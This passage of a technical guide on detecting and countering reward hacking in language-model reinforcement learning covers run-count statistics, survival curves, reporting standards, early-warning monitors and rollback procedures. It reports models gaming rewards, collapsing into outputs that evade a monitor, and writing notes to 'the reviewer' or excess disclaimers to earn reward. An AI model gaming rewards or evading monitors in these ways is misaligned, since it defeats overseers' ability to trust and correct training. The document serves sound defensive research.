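Ten runs per condition, the number that Wong and colleagues and *SimHack* use, is therefore about right for detecting a fivefold cut in the hazard. If the hazard were only halved, ten runs per group would have about a 30% chance of giving a significant result. At the 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run that Wong and colleagues report, 78 runs would take roughly 620 to 940 GPU-hours. The formula is an approximation that works best with many events, so the figure of 13 is the less reliable of the two.

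The calculation of runs per group applies when the hazard stays constant through training, which is roughly the case when onset depends on a lucky discovery. Onsets then range from very early to very late, the two groups overlap a lot, and detecting a 2.5-fold delay would take about 23 runs per group. Five runs per group were enough to detect a delay of that size in the main example because its onsets are bunched, as they would be if every run found the hack early and differed only in how fast it spread. Planting a hack should bunch the onsets in the same way, so it saves runs as well as steps.

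### Telling delay from prevention

A significant difference between treated and untreated runs doesn't show whether the countermeasure prevents hacking or only delays it. In the main example, no clean untreated runs remain after step 140, so later onsets in the treated group don't affect the log-rank test. Its result is exactly the same at step 200, when no treated run has hacked, as at step 400, when all of them have.

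The hazard ratio has the same weakness. Researchers usually estimate it with the Cox proportional hazards model, which assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout training. In the main example, the model's best-fitting ratio is zero, even at step 400. A paper could therefore truthfully report a hazard ratio of zero for a countermeasure that failed in every run. The ratio of the median onsets, 2.5, describes the result much better.

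*An approach to trial design and analysis* describes a joint test for both an overall difference and a treatment effect that changes over time. It needs about 20% more events than the log-rank test. It can't help with the main example, because the untreated runs there are no longer clean and no statistical test can use them.

A countermeasure with a constant hazard ratio above zero delays hacking but doesn't prevent it. If it cuts the hazard fivefold, each treated run is still at risk at every step, and all of them will hack given enough steps. With prevention, some share of the runs never hack, and the Kaplan–Meier curve levels off above zero. Delay and prevention can look identical at the end of a study. The table below uses a simplified model with a constant hazard and an untreated median of 90 steps. The share that never hacks is set to 52% so that the two treated columns match at step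 400.

| Step | Untreated runs still clean | Treated runs still clean if the hazard is cut fivefold | Treated runs still clean if 52% never hack and the rest hack as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 73% | 62% |
| 400 | 5% | 54% | 54% |
| 800 | 0.2% | 29% | 52% |
| 1,600 | about 0% | 9% | 52% |

A team with ten treated runs would have about five clean ones at step 400 whether the countermeasure only slows hacking or prevents it in the way the last column describes. If the team continues those five to step 800, the chance that all of them stay clean is about 5% if the countermeasure only slows hacking and about 82% if it prevents it. Extending the clean runs is therefore much more informative than training five new ones to step 400, which is the reasoning behind the 800-step check by Wong and colleagues.

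The team should extend every run that has not yet hacked, and set the new length before seeing the results, using the same rule as for the original length (the latest untreated onset times the largest delay it wants to rule out). In the main example, the latest untreated onset is step 140, and a 2.5-fold delay moves it to step 350. If the study had stopped at step 250, well past every untreated onset, two of the five treated runs would not yet have hacked. If the team extends only the runs it finds suspicious, or stops as soon as the p-value looks good, the curves will be misleading.

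A curve that stays level for a long time shows only that these runs don't hack at this length. No finite run can prove that a model would never hack, so any claim that a treatment prevents hacking should include the number of steps it covers.

### Slow learners and collapsed runs

A countermeasure can also prevent hacking by stopping the model from learning much. A penalty with many false alarms, or a strong pull toward the starting model, may slow every change in the model's behaviour, including learning to hack. In *SimHack*, the recipe with the lower learning rate probably never reached onset before training ended, although nothing in it targets hacking.

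Suppose the untreated model reaches a solve rate of 30% at step 60 and starts to hack at step 90, while the treated model reaches 30% at step 150 and starts to hack at step 225. Both milestones come 2.5 times as late, so the countermeasure has only slowed training, which a lower learning rate could also have done. If the treated model had reached 30% at step 65 and started to hack at step 225, the delay would be specific to the hack.

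It's best to measure this progress in runs where the loophole is closed, because hacking damages the model's ability at the real task. That means training four kinds of run, with the loophole open or closed and the countermeasure on or off. Comparing the two kinds with the loophole closed shows how much the countermeasure slows ordinary learning. If it slows learning a lot, the team can add an untreated group with a lower learning rate, chosen so that it learns the real task as fast as the treated group.

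Comparing the runs only after they reach the same solve rate is less reliable. Honest success competes with the hack, so a slow learner has less protection from the hack at each step, but its smaller updates also slow the hack's growth. It is hard to predict which effect is larger.

In extreme cases the model stops doing the task. Wong and colleagues saw this in 12 of their 670 runs. In one, the model's answers collapsed at around step 250 into short programs that made no attempt at the puzzle. The monitor didn't flag these, so they earned the small reward for valid code and avoided the penalty. Wong and colleagues count such a run as hacked because the model has learned to evade the monitor. Counting only the usual kind of hack would make it look like a success for the countermeasure, since it contains none.

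Collapsed runs also distort the Kaplan–Meier curve. Suppose that out of ten treated runs, four collapse at step 100, three hack at step 200 and three are still clean at step 400. If the team treats the collapsed runs as censored, three of the six runs at risk hack at step 200, so the estimated hacking rate is 50%. But only 30% of the runs hacked, and another 30% were clean and still learning. Censoring is meant for runs that might still hack later, and a collapsed model is unlikely to.

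Medical statisticians call this a competing risk, because one event prevents the other. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes two ways to define the hazard. One includes only runs that have neither hacked nor collapsed, and measures how strongly those runs tend to hack. The other keeps collapsed runs in the denominator, and gives the 30%. Whichever a team uses, it should also report the number of collapsed runs, since a countermeasure that ruins four runs in ten isn't usable.

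### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a countermeasure prevents or reduces reward hacking should report the following for both the treated and the untreated runs.

- **The onset rule.** The definition of a hack, the share of rollouts that marks onset, and whether the conclusion changes with another reasonable share.
- **Every run.** Its onset step, or its last step if it stayed clean, with the hacking rate at that step. Ten runs per group take up very little space in a table.
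- **Why runs ended.** The planned length, the learning-rate schedule, and the reason for any run that stopped early, restarted or is missing from the results.
- **The curves.** A Kaplan–Meier plot for each group, with the number of runs still at risk printed below it. *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research* describes a plot of this kind, and the numbers show readers when the right-hand end of a curve rests on two or three runs.
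- **The test.** The method, chosen before the results came in, and the p-value.
- **The limit on a zero.** If no treated run hacked, the highest hacking rate that the number of runs can't rule out, such as 26% for ten runs.
- **The margin past onset.** The latest untreated onset, and how many times longer the treated runs continued. A study whose untreated runs all hacked by step 140 and whose treated runs stopped at step 200 can rule out only delays of up to about 1.4-fold.
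- **Learning on the real task.** Scores during training with the loophole closed, with and without the countermeasure, and the number of collapsed runs.
- **Any planting.** How the researchers planted the hack, how common it was at the start of training, and whether any long unplanted runs found a different one.

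## Watching a longer run for a hack the study missed

A comparison of treated and untreated runs covers only the hacks that appear by its last step, and the real training run may be much longer. But the team can monitor the real run and roll it back if a hack appears.

The obvious measure, the share of rollouts that contain a hack, leaves little time to react once the hack starts to spread, and someone has to know what the hack looks like to count it. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that change earlier or that don't need a list of known hacks.

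### Asking the model about hacks

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition programming problems. They based the reward on an incomplete set of tests and used a complete set to check which programs worked. At intervals, they gave the model a fixed collection of programs, some honest and some hacks. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass those tests without solving the task. The model saw no test results, and two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5.

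The researchers call the combined ability PRIME, after the initials of the title. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks on which all three answers earn at least 4.

| What happened | Training step |
|---|---|
| The model could judge whether a program is correct | 27 |
| It could predict what the tests would accept | 47 |
| It could explain how a program exploits the gap | 103 |
| The PRIME score reached 0.35 | 124 |
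| At least 25% of rollouts were hacks, in two evaluations in a row | 164 |

The score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before hacking took hold. When the score was near 0.55, hacking took hold within about 20 steps, and when it was near 0.15, hacking took more than 60 steps to take hold. The score also predicted how common hacking would become. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores, 18% for the middle group and 37% for those with high scores. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

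This comparison controls for the current hacking rate but not for the training step. Later checkpoints are closer to the onset of hacking and also tend to have higher scores, so the score may predict onset partly because it rises with the training step.

The 40-step lead also depends on a definition that places onset late. In one example the researchers trace through training, the model already submits a rewarded hack at step 40, 84 steps before the PRIME score reaches 0.35. A log of rewarded hacks would have given an earlier warning. The score needs a collection of known hacks, and a team that has such a collection can usually count the hacks directly.

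The questions may be more useful when a model moves from one hack to another. When the researchers closed two of the three kinds of exploit, hacking shifted to the third, and the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

A team would have to set the alarm level separately for each model. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended training with a PRIME score of 0.82 and a hacking rate of 48%, while the 14B Qwen model ended with a slightly lower score of 0.78 but a higher hacking rate of 65%.

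The researchers also detected the three abilities in the model's internal activity, a few steps before they appeared in its answers. But they built the detectors from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over. A team could use such detectors as a warning only if hacking had already appeared in an earlier run, perhaps an untreated one or one with a planted hack.

### Estimating the chance of a hack that hasn't appeared

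EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a hack occurred while it was still too rare to count directly. It used importance sampling, which samples in a way that makes a rare event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions with no reasoning attached. When this copy, the donor, then reasoned about a problem, it often drifted toward the hack. They took the first few words of its reasoning, made the original model continue from there, and checked whether the result was a hack. The estimate of the hacking rate is

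$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts, $y_i$ is the borrowed opening and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The probability of the opening is $p(y_i)$ under the original model and $q(y_i)$ under the donor.

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the original model would write it once in a million. Each hack that follows then counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack. If 20 of 100 attempts hack, the estimated rate is 0.002%, found without sampling hundreds of thousands of ordinary answers.

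EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS 20B as fine-tuning gradually taught the model to hack, and also measured the true rate by sampling thousands of ordinary answers.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacking rate | Measured hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

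Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates are too low by two to five orders of magnitude. For a run of 100,000 rollouts, the first estimate implies 0.0003 hacks and the measured rate about 29, so a team relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that its run was safe. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is based on only two hacks in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. The late estimates above 100% are impossible as probabilities and show how noisy the weights are.

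The method misses hacks that begin in ways the donor rarely writes. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, none of these words appeared in 62.5% of the 56 hacks. By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 hacks. Early hacks mostly looked accidental, while the openings borrowed from the donor pushed the model toward deliberate hacks.

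The PRIME researchers saw a similar change under reinforcement learning. At step 40, the model's reasoning justified 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. At step 200, it justified 14% and described 74% as wrong. A monitor that looks for signs of intent is therefore likely to miss the first rewarded hacks, which matter most for an early warning.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates and used its slope to predict whether the hacking rate would ever pass 10%. With three checkpoints, every type that passed 10% had a steeper slope than every type that didn't. Slopes based on openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model separated the two groups less well, and those based on openings written by Claude did about as well as guessing.

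EleutherAI gives two main reasons to doubt this result. The first is that it used supervised fine-tuning, which was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning shows the model examples of hacks at every step, so the hack rate climbs steadily. In reinforcement learning, a rare hack becomes more frequent very slowly for most of the time before onset, so there might be no visible slope until it is nearly too late.

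The second is that the comparison was too easy. Of the 16 cases, 6 passed 10% and 10 didn't. Eight of those ten came from control models that had never trained on exploits, and only two came from the exploit-trained model, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model learning to hack from one learning something else. Random slopes would put those two below the six that passed 10% once in 28 tries. That is suggestive, but EleutherAI says two cases can't support a confident conclusion. A better test would compare hacks that emerged with hacks that didn't in the same reinforcement learning run.

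### Finding hacks that nobody listed

Both methods start from hacks the researchers already know. Finding an unknown one requires reading the rollouts and noticing what has changed.

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches training logs for shortcuts. It receives the step, prompt, answer, rubric and score of each rollout, but not the clean score or the hidden bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to spread rapidly. If no candidate holds up, the agent reports nothing.

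The researchers tested it on their six runs in which hacking took over, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus powering the agent. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning one step at a time.

| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
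| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The detection agent is off by 20 steps on average, and by fewer than 8 without the layout run, where it is off by 82 steps but its estimate still falls within the reference range of 301 to 443. Since all six runs hacked, the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms on clean runs. The agent also relies on the contrast between early and late answers, so it is better at dating a hack that has already spread than at giving early warning.

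Dynalize, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, penalizes reward hacks as it finds them during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the previous step's 512 rollouts, along with their scores and whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every rollout against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes a penalty when the model being trained stops triggering it.

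The researchers, mostly from the company Sword Health, trained one model on counselling replies and another on short stories, for 200 steps each. With the reward model alone, the counselling model's score on a separate test, MindEval, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last 50 steps. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84. The story-writing results showed the same pattern. Dynalize therefore lengthened the useful part of training, though the counselling model's score still fell to 3.80 by step 200. Each result appears to come from a single run.

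Dynalize can't penalize a habit until it shows up in the sample. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it rose just as fast until a penalty for it was added. Dynalize adds a penalty only if there is evidence from at least two of the 16 prompts in the sample. By a simplified calculation, a habit that appears at random in 1% of rollouts meets that condition in about 4% of samples, compared with 47% for a habit in 5% of rollouts and 84% for one in 10%. A habit that spreads over a hundred steps gives Dynalize many chances to detect it, but a hack that goes from 5% to half of all rollouts in 20 steps gives it only about four.

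The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by training it on about 15,000 extra pairs of answers, in which the answer showing a discovered habit was labeled as worse. The model trained with the repaired reward model hacked it too, mostly in new ways.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

When a hack appears, a team can fix the scorer and continue training, or first return to an earlier checkpoint. The PRIME researchers' results favour going back. Training on the complete tests suppressed their model's hacking but left its PRIME score almost unchanged. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking took hold again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A team that only repairs the scorer may therefore keep a model that is quick to hack if another loophole turns up.

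Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of a large reinforcement learning run on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning them. The post doesn't give hacking rates or report whether the habits came back.

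Anthropic also admits that it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in that model's training. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In some cases, automated monitors had flagged a flawed environment, but human reviewers had dismissed the flag as a false alarm.

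OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a later review of one training run found complex forms of cheating becoming more common, and that training then reinforced them.

Also in August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it assessed its models' behavior with smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Smaller runs are a sensible first check, but they can miss reward hacks that appear late in training.

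The earlier the checkpoint, the more training the team has to repeat, but the easier the countermeasure's job becomes. Suppose a hack takes over at step 300 of a run planned for 1,000 steps. From a checkpoint at step 150, the hack needed another 150 steps. To keep the remaining 850 steps clean, the countermeasure has to slow it by a factor of 850/150, or about 5.7. From step 50, the factor is 950/250, or 3.8, and the team repeats 250 steps instead of 150. (This assumes that the countermeasure slows the hack by a constant factor.)

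### An alarm-and-return procedure

The following procedure combines these results and is not a published protocol.

1. **Log the first rewarded hack.** Save every rollout with its reward, and grade a sample from each step with a stricter check than the one that sets the reward. Grading 32 rollouts per step has a 96% chance of catching a hack that makes up 1% of rollouts within ten steps. Once the team knows what the hack looks like, it can search the saved rollouts for the first one that earned reward.
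2. **Keep the early checkpoints.** Save one every 10 or 20 steps and don't overwrite any until the run is over, because the first rewarded hack may turn out to be much older than the alarm.
3. **Set the alarm level before training.** Use planted or untreated runs to see how many steps pass between each possible level and onset, and choose one that leaves time to react. Keep the alarm's monitor out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade it.
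4. **Stop and go back.** When the alarm sounds, return to a checkpoint from before the first rewarded hack. If the date comes from a detection agent, allow for errors like the 82 steps in the layout run.
5. **Retest the countermeasure on the new hack.** Start several treated and untreated runs from the clean checkpoint, and resume the main run only if the untreated runs hack again and the treated ones stay clean well past that point.

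With an exact check, the alarm can go off at the first rewarded hack. An imperfect monitor needs a higher threshold. Suppose it catches 90% of hacks and, as in the earlier example, wrongly flags about 13 of 256 rollouts per step, with a standard deviation of 3.5. An alarm set at 24 flags would go off by mistake about once in 400 steps, and a real hack would have to reach roughly 5% of rollouts to have an even chance of setting it off. Adding up the flags over five steps and raising the threshold to match would lower that share to about 2%, but would delay the alarm by a few steps.

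The retest can take fairly little compute because it starts from a checkpoint shortly before the hack appeared. If the first rewarded hack came at step 260 and the hack took over at step 300, untreated runs from a checkpoint at step 240 should hack after about 60 steps. Five treated and five untreated runs of 150 steps would then take 1,500 steps, compared with 3,900 for ten runs from the start to the same point. If the untreated runs stay clean, the original run probably found the hack by luck after the checkpoint, and the team can plant the new hack using the examples in its log.

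The retest should also use episodes as long as those in the real run, since some hacks appear only after many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly recommends testing finished models on tasks as long as those they will really do. When employees used a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.
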